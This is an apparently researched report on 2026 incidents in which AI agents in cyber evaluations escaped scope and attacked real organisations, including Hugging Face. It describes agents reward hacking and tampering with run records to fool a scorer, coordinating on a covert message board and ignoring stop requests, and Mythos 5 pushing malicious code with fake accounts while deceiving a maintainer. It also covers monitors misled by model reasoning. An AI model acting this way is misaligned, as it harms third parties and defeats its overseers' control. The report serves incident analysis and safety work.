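The problem appeared in ExploitGym a month later, on 26 June, when agents in one run gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other systems. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

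Agents kept their administrator access to the service for another week, until the volume of their activity crashed it late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day, discovered the unauthorised access and took the service offline. They rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the route to administrator rights and reported the flaw to JFrog. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders of the response did not know about the board or understand the significance of agents communicating. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

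### The break-in

Soon after the repair, just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached a public website through the rebuilt service. That evening another agent found a new way to leave messages there. Its task was impossible because the program it was attacking discarded the output of the flaw the agent was supposed to use, so exploiting the flaw could never reveal the flag. The agent posted a request for help, and within three hours 53 agents had sent 1,188 messages.

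On 9 July, agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, giving them a more convenient base on the internet. The next day, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board.

The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the way Hugging Face processed datasets, first to extract credentials and then to run their own commands on its servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. OpenAI found that agents had run code on 41 production workers. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, including a 731-megabyte file from CyberGym, a related benchmark. On 13 July they altered a private repository and proposed the change for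 review, but it never reached Hugging Face's live software.

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board by the end of 13 July, a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack quickly took part.

These agents divided up the work. One issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Others gave up their chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group. They also got in each other's way and sometimes ignored requests to stop. A large share shut down at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

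### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion "end to end" to an autonomous AI agent system and said the company had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. OpenAI did not yet realise that the agents were its own. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

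A separate attack, on OpenAI's own systems, alerted the company. Agents had turned back to those systems after 13 July, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster. Monitoring software flagged unusual use of credentials that day, and responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because of the intrusion, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same event. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

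Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details than the first statement had given, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. According to a later Fortune article (2026), Hugging Face then published a 23-page post-mortem with contributions from OpenAI, while OpenAI's own update consisted of seven bullet points. The update disclosed that agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

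### How the faults combined

Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for another way to pass. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. If this figure counts each task once, they discussed no more than 15 of the other 700. Agents with solvable tasks seem to have had little need for the board.

Training had probably made the research model more inclined to look for such a way. In one training task, an agent had to set a post's update time on a simulated social network to a particular value, but the interface had no function for this. The agent gained administrator rights over its machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Some agents also learned in training to collaborate through improvised channels, even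 when OpenAI had not given them its teamwork tool.

OpenAI had blocked direct access to the internet, but it had given agents that were supposed to be isolated a shared package service that could reach it. Flaws in the service let the agents communicate with each other and reach the outside world. Removing the shared credential on 5 and 6 July was not enough, because agents could still use parts of the service without it.

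Switching off classifiers that block attacks is justified when evaluators need to measure a model's full ability. That need doesn't justify leaving out monitors that read an agent's reasoning and alert staff, since the agent can still show what it can do until somebody intervenes. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations.

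OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved the monitors' ability to detect this behaviour after studying the incident. An alert also does little good if nobody acts on it, as happened on 27 June.

At least two groups at OpenAI, the team in late May and the responders in June, had seen signs of the message board before the service crashed. This information apparently did not reach the people leading the response in July, who treated the crash as an ordinary security fault. They closed the known route and restarted the tests without removing the impossible tasks, so many agents had the same reason as before to look for another route.

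### What the agents were after

In its first statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) explained the intrusion as an attempt to steal test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. It described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". METR concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had used public material to work out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right one for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second check on how they had obtained the flag. No honest attempt at an impossible task can pass that check, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer or interfere with it, and hoped that Hugging Face held the scorer's code or records of earlier runs. Some agents also tampered with records of their own runs, apparently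 to deceive the scorer rather than people.

METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Most had more than one reason for joining.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
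| Looking for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or records. These figures are rough because METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail and relied for its analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The high number in the second row suggests that OpenAI's first account was incomplete rather than wrong.

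The agents kept going for days after they had the flags, which is better evidence for METR's view. OpenAI acknowledged this in August, although it still listed the search for solutions online as a primary cause.

OpenAI's version of the test did not have the second check. Any agent could have submitted its flag on 9 July and passed without attacking anyone. That would have made the score worthless, but the agents would probably not have attacked Hugging Face. Stricter scoring is normally an improvement, but on an impossible task it means an agent can pass only by defeating the scorer. The agents also had no "safe exit", in OpenAI's phrase, from a task they couldn't solve.

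### Security lapse or misaligned behaviour

OpenAI at first treated the event as a security matter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026). The headline of Fatimah's article, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, put the blame on the model.

There is a good case for Altman's description. OpenAI had asked its models to hack, removed some of their safeguards and given them a faulty service to work with. A better sandbox might have contained them whatever they tried. OpenAI also has some evidence that the setting mattered. In a test it created after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the ChatGPT harness and its standing instructions.

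The agents' instructions limited them to one flaw in one program, and METR found that they often recognised that they were going beyond this. In the transcripts it examined on this point, no agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR also searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a person. It found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone.

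Some agents showed restraint. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused to join. Another asked the group whether it could use the hijacked application at Modal to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulative. Such restraint was easily overcome, though. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

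In May, an agent filling in a spreadsheet tried to break through its network restrictions, although nobody had asked it to hack anything. This is the strongest reason to think that the intrusion was more than a hacking test that got out of hand. By August, OpenAI had accepted that the causes included both misaligned behaviour (reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and adopting other agents' goals) and missing safeguards, along with its own poor handling of early warnings.

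OpenAI now calls the incident a "warning shot", but its technical report also describes it as an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. The "outlier" description is not very convincing, because broken tasks are common in agent benchmarks and OpenAI's agents had been misusing the package service for two months before the attack.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, removed the package service from the test environment and, at first, cut off all outbound network access there. By 25 July it had locked away the research model and stopped all training and use of it. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

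The longer-term security measures are meant to work even when an agent defeats one barrier. Risky code must now run in virtual machines, which separate it more strongly from the host computer. Two independent sets of network controls surround it, and OpenAI is isolating or replacing shared services that agents could use to bypass them. High-risk workloads can have no internet access, direct or indirect, apart from a controlled cache for tasks that need it. OpenAI is also developing tools that use its own models to search for weaknesses in these defences.

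Monitors must now read the agents' reasoning in every training run or evaluation that uses tools and involves a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, on-call staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who must be told about a warning and who can approve a restart, and it plans to shut down evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert.

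OpenAI is changing its training to address the agents' behaviour. It is expanding its use of scorers that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building exercises that teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, including other agents.

OpenAI does not commit in either of its August documents to removing impossible tasks before a test begins. Identifying these tasks in ExploitGym would be difficult, because failing to find an exploit does not prove that none exists. Testers could keep only the tasks with a known exploit, which include some based on the Linux kernel. But they would lose many of the hardest problems, and agents might find the published solutions.

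An easier precaution would be to limit how long agents can work on tasks that no model has ever solved. OpenAI found that the longer agents reasoned, the more likely they were to join the message board. But OpenAI had let some agents work for so long in order to measure the most a model can do, and a limit would make that harder.

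## Tests of Claude and other models that were wrongly connected to the internet

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. It found that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cyber tests built by Irregular, a contractor that evaluates models for several leading developers. OpenAI, Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had done the same in Irregular's tests. Irregular's test environments already had internet access, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face case had exploited unknown software flaws to get out of their sandbox.

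### The open connection

All of Anthropic's incidents happened during capture-the-flag tasks. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines it used could reach the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company knew about the connection.

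The prompts also described a target without saying which systems Claude could attack or where it could look for the flag. This omission made the false statement about internet access more harmful, because a model that believes it is offline has reason to treat everything it can reach as part of the exercise. Anthropic now recommends an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim ("You do not have internet access"). If the network rules fail, the claim becomes false but the instruction still applies.

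Anthropic had switched off the classifiers that block hacking in its released models, as is usual in such tests. The models still had their normal safety training, unlike the helpful-only versions that testers sometimes use.

### What the four models did

Four Claude models broke into outside systems in seven runs lasting about 10 to 34 hours each. The earliest case, in January 2026, involved a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally disabled its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's harness made the quit command fail. It tried to give up seven more times. It also found an outside organisation's machine, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information.

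In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which had almost the same name as the fictional company in the task. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent most of its time on the intended target without finding the flag before turning to the second company. It knew that this company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. Across the four runs, the model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run, it also downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted an account.

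Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package for the fictional company to install on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems installed the package before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes that they all belonged to security firms that routinely check new packages for malware. One firm's system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database.

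An internal research model lost its target machine when the test environment shut that machine down after 24 hours, as configured. The model searched for the machine, reached the internet and ran experiments to find out whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

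Two of the four tasks therefore became impossible during the run, and in a third the model had tried the intended target for hours without success. An open connection was most dangerous when the intended route had failed. Mythos 5 is an exception, since it reached the internet on the 30th of its 1,881 actions. Anthropic does not know whether that task's designers intended the kind of solution Mythos 5 tried, which suggests that the company knew little about the tests it was relying on.

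### How Anthropic found the incidents

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. It identified three incidents by 24 July, told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. Six of them, about one in 23,500, led to a break-in.

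To work this quickly, Anthropic had an AI agent search the transcripts, but it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs, which included the January incident, in August while collecting material for METR's independent investigation.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including non-cyber evaluations, training runs and the logs of agents launched by other agents. It first searched these for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

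This kind of search can still miss incidents. Nobody reviews a transcript that has none of the signs used in the first stage. The second stage relies on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour, and the reasoning in a transcript can mislead the model reviewing it. When Anthropic tried one of its regular monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The wider search did find that incident, but finding four known cases again is a weak test of how well it finds unknown ones.

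The earliest of the three incidents announced in July happened in April, so at least one organisation went roughly three months or more without being told. The organisation attacked in January waited at least six months. By the time Anthropic published its account, it had reached only two of the first three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling such cases, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The practices include coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. They cover significant uninstructed actions that breach the operator's explicit or implicit limits, so an agent's break-in can count as an incident even if the prompt set no explicit limits.

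### From operational failure to misaligned behaviour

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had often described the internet as simulated, and Anthropic took these descriptions as sincere. It was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped on its own. Security experts also blamed people. Aviv Nahum, who runs Above Security, called the failures "preventable security mistakes" in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*.

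A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a security failure combined with two alignment problems. In its full assessment on 9 September, the company called these problems biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and recklessness means continuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

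The evidence against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Anthropic showed each result from the run separately to other copies of the model, which classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified such signs in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

Researchers also edited the transcript and reran the model from chosen points. In one experiment, they restarted it just before it committed to publishing the package and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model noted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%.

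Stronger interventions changed its behaviour. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never published the package by the original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it. A reminder to stay within the named targets stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's momentum overrode the instruction.

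The internal research model looks worse than it did in July. When Anthropic replayed its run from the moment it recognised the real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. It may therefore have stopped by luck originally, though a model with many separate chances to stop could still be likely to do so eventually.

Opus 4.7 acted against the company much less often when told that it lacked permission. Evidence that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the share of reruns in which the model acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and in most of the remaining cases it only read data. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced the share to zero.

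Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity for doubts they had not expressed. It found hints of such doubts in Mythos 5, but the tools it used can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats this evidence as weak. The reruns are also limited because they start partway through a run, when the model may already have begun to misbehave, and because other models graded most of the results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between edited and unedited reruns more than any single percentage, because a badly calibrated grader affects both kinds of rerun.

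The experts who blamed the test environment had good reason to, and Anthropic still believes that a sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents. But the open connection doesn't explain why Mythos 5 went ahead just as often after acknowledging that its target might be real. If it had been willing to act because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, stronger evidence that the target was real should have made it more cautious.

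### Simulated replications

Four incidents are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built simulated versions and ran eight of its models in them. The first scenario is a capture-the-flag task with no solution within its stated scope. Severely harmful actions in this scenario include breaking into a third party's system, planting a malicious package and deceiving a person. The second scenario gives the model ordinary coding and data tasks that it cannot complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

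| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Attempted escape in coding and data tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5. In the capture-the-flag scenario, however, they did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which had attacked real organisations. The sandbox escape results are better evidence that newer models have improved.

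Anthropic warns against taking the absolute rates literally. An AI auditor ran the simulated scenarios and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often a deployed model would meet an impossible task with unclear limits. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly described its surroundings, or at least the people in them, as fake.

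This last caveat offers limited reassurance, because Mythos 5 and the internal research model also wrongly described the internet as simulated in the real incidents. If a model is more likely to do harm when it judges its environment to be simulated, other people's safety depends on how well it can distinguish simulated environments from real ones. Anthropic acknowledges that models may not be able to do this reliably.

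A third scenario imitated parts of the Hugging Face attack. None of Anthropic's production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that faulty training environments can produce the behaviour that makes a containment failure dangerous.

Anthropic could not trace Mythos 5's behaviour to a single cause in training, but it found a decision that it now regards as a mistake. It had built impossible training tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure, and had trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them. Anthropic chose the version trained without them because employees found it more usable and weak evidence suggested that the tasks made models lazy. In a later experiment, a copy of Mythos 5 with more training on tasks of this kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point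 scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Some of Mythos 5's ordinary training tasks were also broken. When faults in simulated websites and applications blocked the intended solution, the model sometimes guessed passwords or made up data, reasoning that this was acceptable in a simulation. These episodes accounted for about 0.025% of its training. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of the tasks.

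### What Anthropic changed

Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic admits that its earlier security work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It paused its external cyber evaluations and, briefly, its internal ones. A new classifier monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's later tests, monitors of this type reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents.

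The classifiers on Anthropic's released models would also have stopped these runs, as the company said in July. But the instructions for a hacking exercise trigger them almost immediately, so they would block legitimate tests too. A useful monitor has to distinguish attacks on the intended target from attacks on anyone else.

Anthropic has also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to several practices. Their sandboxes should have no internet access by default, and they should verify this before every evaluation. They should have the model look for ways out of the sandbox, offline and under close supervision. They should specify in every prompt which targets and actions are in scope, and a live monitor should end any run that goes beyond them. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will first work with the evaluator to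 determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope.

Evaluators must also confirm that every task is solvable in principle, a commitment OpenAI did not make in its August documents. This would remove a common reason for agents to look elsewhere, but it would not have prevented the January incident or the one involving the internal research model, because those targets worked at the start and failed during the run. A working way to quit would probably have helped more. The January model tried to use its quit command, but the command did not work. When Anthropic reran the internal model with permission to end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

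Stating the scope in the prompt may also be less effective than it appears. Anthropic thinks a clear statement would probably have kept Claude off the internet. But the reminder given to Mythos 5 lost more than half its effect within three steps, and these runs lasted more than a thousand steps. An instruction at the start of a prompt may hold up better than a reminder inserted after the model has begun an attack, but testers should not rely on it.

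### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had been involved too, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August. The circumstances closely resemble those of the Opus 4.7 incident. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access, and the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. The model exploited a basic weakness in the real website and used credentials it found to operate the site. This case is separate from the Hugging Face attack and from a British government test that deliberately gave OpenAI and Anthropic models internet access.

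Meta confirmed its own case the next day. It attributed the break-in to a misconfiguration by Irregular and said its model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the other company's internal systems. In a letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure.

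By then reporters were asking how many other cases there were. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reported that Irregular also listed Google as a customer. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients. Irregular later said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July.

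Google's case became public only on 18 September, when the Wall Street Journal reported it. Gemini had entered three organisations' systems in May during a test at Irregular, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. The first organisation shared its name with the fictional company in the task, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026).

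Google says Gemini stopped each time it realised that a target was real, and that it made sure the three organisations knew. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the model took no information. Google has not named the specific model or the organisations, so outsiders cannot check this account. Anthropic's replays also show that one decision to stop is weak evidence of what a model would usually do.

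### One contractor, several scenarios

All four developers used the same contractor, and in every case the model could reach the internet because of how the contractor's environment was set up. A second cause, a match between a fictional name and a real one, explains the Opus 4.7 runs, the OpenAI incident and at least one of the three Google break-ins, but not the malicious package, the internal research model's attack or the January incident.

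Irregular published its account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, later in August. It focuses on the name match, which it attributes to "human oversight". Irregular normally checks that an invented company name does not belong to a real business or website, but the real domain was obscure and the check missed it. Models from several customers then attacked the domain. Irregular says it has fixed the problem and that the affected parties have been notified.

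Irregular argues that all the disclosures concern one issue that "originated from a single evaluation scenario". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario and the January incident involved another task in the same environment. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that incidents with a common cause are still separate incidents. The article notes that Irregular gives no total number of incidents, and Woodward adds that an outside reader could not disprove anything in Irregular's account.

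The company's explanation for missing the break-ins is more convincing. A hacking test is meant to produce attacks, so ordinary security software raises alarms constantly. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. That explains why the attacks were hard to spot, but an open internet connection is much easier to find. An automatic check before each run could have detected it without any analysis of the model's behaviour. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that this was a matter of "basic control measures" (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026).

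Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. This supports deciding on access deliberately and supervising it, but it does not justify telling a model that it is offline when it isn't. Semafor reported that Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

### The risk of a shared test builder

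When several developers rely on one company to build their tests, a single mistake can affect all of them. An open connection exposed outside organisations to models from four of the largest AI developers, and none of those developers noticed until Anthropic reviewed its transcripts in July. Each could see only its own runs. During one attack, Opus 4.7 found user accounts with names like "ctf@example.com" on the real company's system. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents created these accounts, possibly parallel runs of Claude or another developer's model. Only Irregular could compare runs across developers, and it also missed the pattern.

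The developers share responsibility for this. Irregular says it has to run thousands of simulations for each new model, typically within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to check the environment or read the transcripts. Developers set their own release schedules and could allow more time. They could also have tested the connection themselves, which would have been much easier than reviewing hundreds of millions of transcripts afterwards.

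One advantage of a shared contractor is that it can warn other developers when one of them finds a fault. Anthropic informed Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. If each developer had used a different contractor, a single mistake would have done less damage, but one developer's discovery might not have helped the others. However, the contractor has to pass on what it learns, and its customers may prefer silence. Google knew about its case for about seven weeks before confirming it publicly.

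The same mistake could also distort test results. If a shared task has a broken target, several developers may underestimate their models' hacking ability at once, and their matching results would look like confirmation. Lab-neutral evaluation makes this risk harder to avoid because it requires the same tests for every developer. Comparable results may be worth that risk, but only if someone other than the test builder inspects the environment, both initially and after each change the builder makes.

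## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber test and its follow-up

On 28 July 2026, while Anthropic was still tracing its own incidents, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its cyber tests had been acting against real people and organisations. This time the internet connection was deliberate, and AISI had also switched off the developers' classifiers. AISI is a government body, but it relies on developers' goodwill for access to their models because it has no legal power to compel it, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

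### What the agents did

The test compared an existing cyber range with a new one. AISI ran seven models across the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of those runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by corrupting software that the target uses. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model first tried methods that the task allowed. When these failed, it concluded that the target got software from GitHub, a website where developers share code, and searched there for related projects. It chose one whose maintainer had no connection to the test, proposed a change containing malicious code, and used fake accounts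 to press the maintainer to accept it. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to correct it and tried to add the code again. The maintainer never accepted the change.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were milder. It used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible, opened accounts with outside providers, and made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet. The setup did not work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

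Anthropic later examined the other eight Mythos 5 runs. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of them the model tried to plant instructions for AI code reviewers, and in six it repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password. AISI had said that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack its systems. That can be true only if the evaluation computer counts as part of the sandbox.

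AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It acknowledges, however, that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

### What the numbers support

The number of actions exaggerates the difference between the models, because one agent's sustained effort produced most of the 19 actions. Counting runs gives a fairer comparison. The last column of this table gives a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true rates consistent with the result.

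| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

Two equally prone models would differ by this much only about 2% of the time if their runs were independent, which they were not. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol's only case involved a leftover token, presumably from Mythos 5. Without that token, it might have had no case, or it might have found another way. The uncertainty is therefore larger than the table suggests.

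The clean record of the other five models means even less. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model as prone to incidents as Mythos 5 would have none in nine runs about one time in eight. The test shows that Mythos 5 will cause such incidents fairly often under these conditions. It can't rank the other models, and it doesn't give a rate for ordinary use, where classifiers are on and tasks are usually solvable.

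### Why it happened

AISI says the basic cause was persistence, as the agents kept looking for a way to finish a hard task. The other causes it names were all within its own control.

The first was open internet access. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

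Some of the prompts were also wrong. They prohibited access to the network that agents needed for the intended solution, so an agent that followed its instructions could not succeed. This is another broken task, but the fault was in the instructions rather than the target. AISI doubts that the error fully explains the behaviour, because agents also went out of scope in some runs with correct instructions.

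Mythos 5 received the faulty prompt in 10 runs, and in seven of them it tried to attack the forbidden network anyway, according to XenoSpectrum. (These are not the same 10 runs as the ones with out-of-scope actions.) The network was simulated, so nobody outside was at risk. Still, the result suggests that writing limits into an agent's prompt may not be enough to contain it.

AISI's prompt named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but it did not say how they could use their internet access. According to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities*, AISI explained in its technical report that the need for such instructions was not clear in advance, partly because the models had been trained to follow their developers' rules of conduct. AISI had removed the outer safeguards and was therefore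 relying on the models' training to keep them within bounds.

A later experiment suggests that clearer instructions would have helped, at least with some models. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports on simulated hacking tests of OpenAI's newer model at AISI. In the ten scenarios where it misbehaved most, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49. This is a large improvement, but a failure rate of 8% is still too high for an evaluator that runs thousands of tests.

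The same experiment exposed a weakness in a standard harness that many evaluators use, including AISI. GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs in those scenarios. No person was there to answer, so the harness always replied "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". The model treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after recognising that the message was automated. Testers would want an agent to ask before it attacks a stranger, and pausing the run at that point would be much safer than telling the agent to go ahead.

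### Detection, disclosure and repair

The last cause was that nobody was watching the runs live. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious change on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

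The response to the alert was fast, but the out-of-scope activity had begun on 25 July. The alert came from an odd traffic pattern, not from detecting that an agent was deceiving a stranger. Monitoring built for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, as AISI says.

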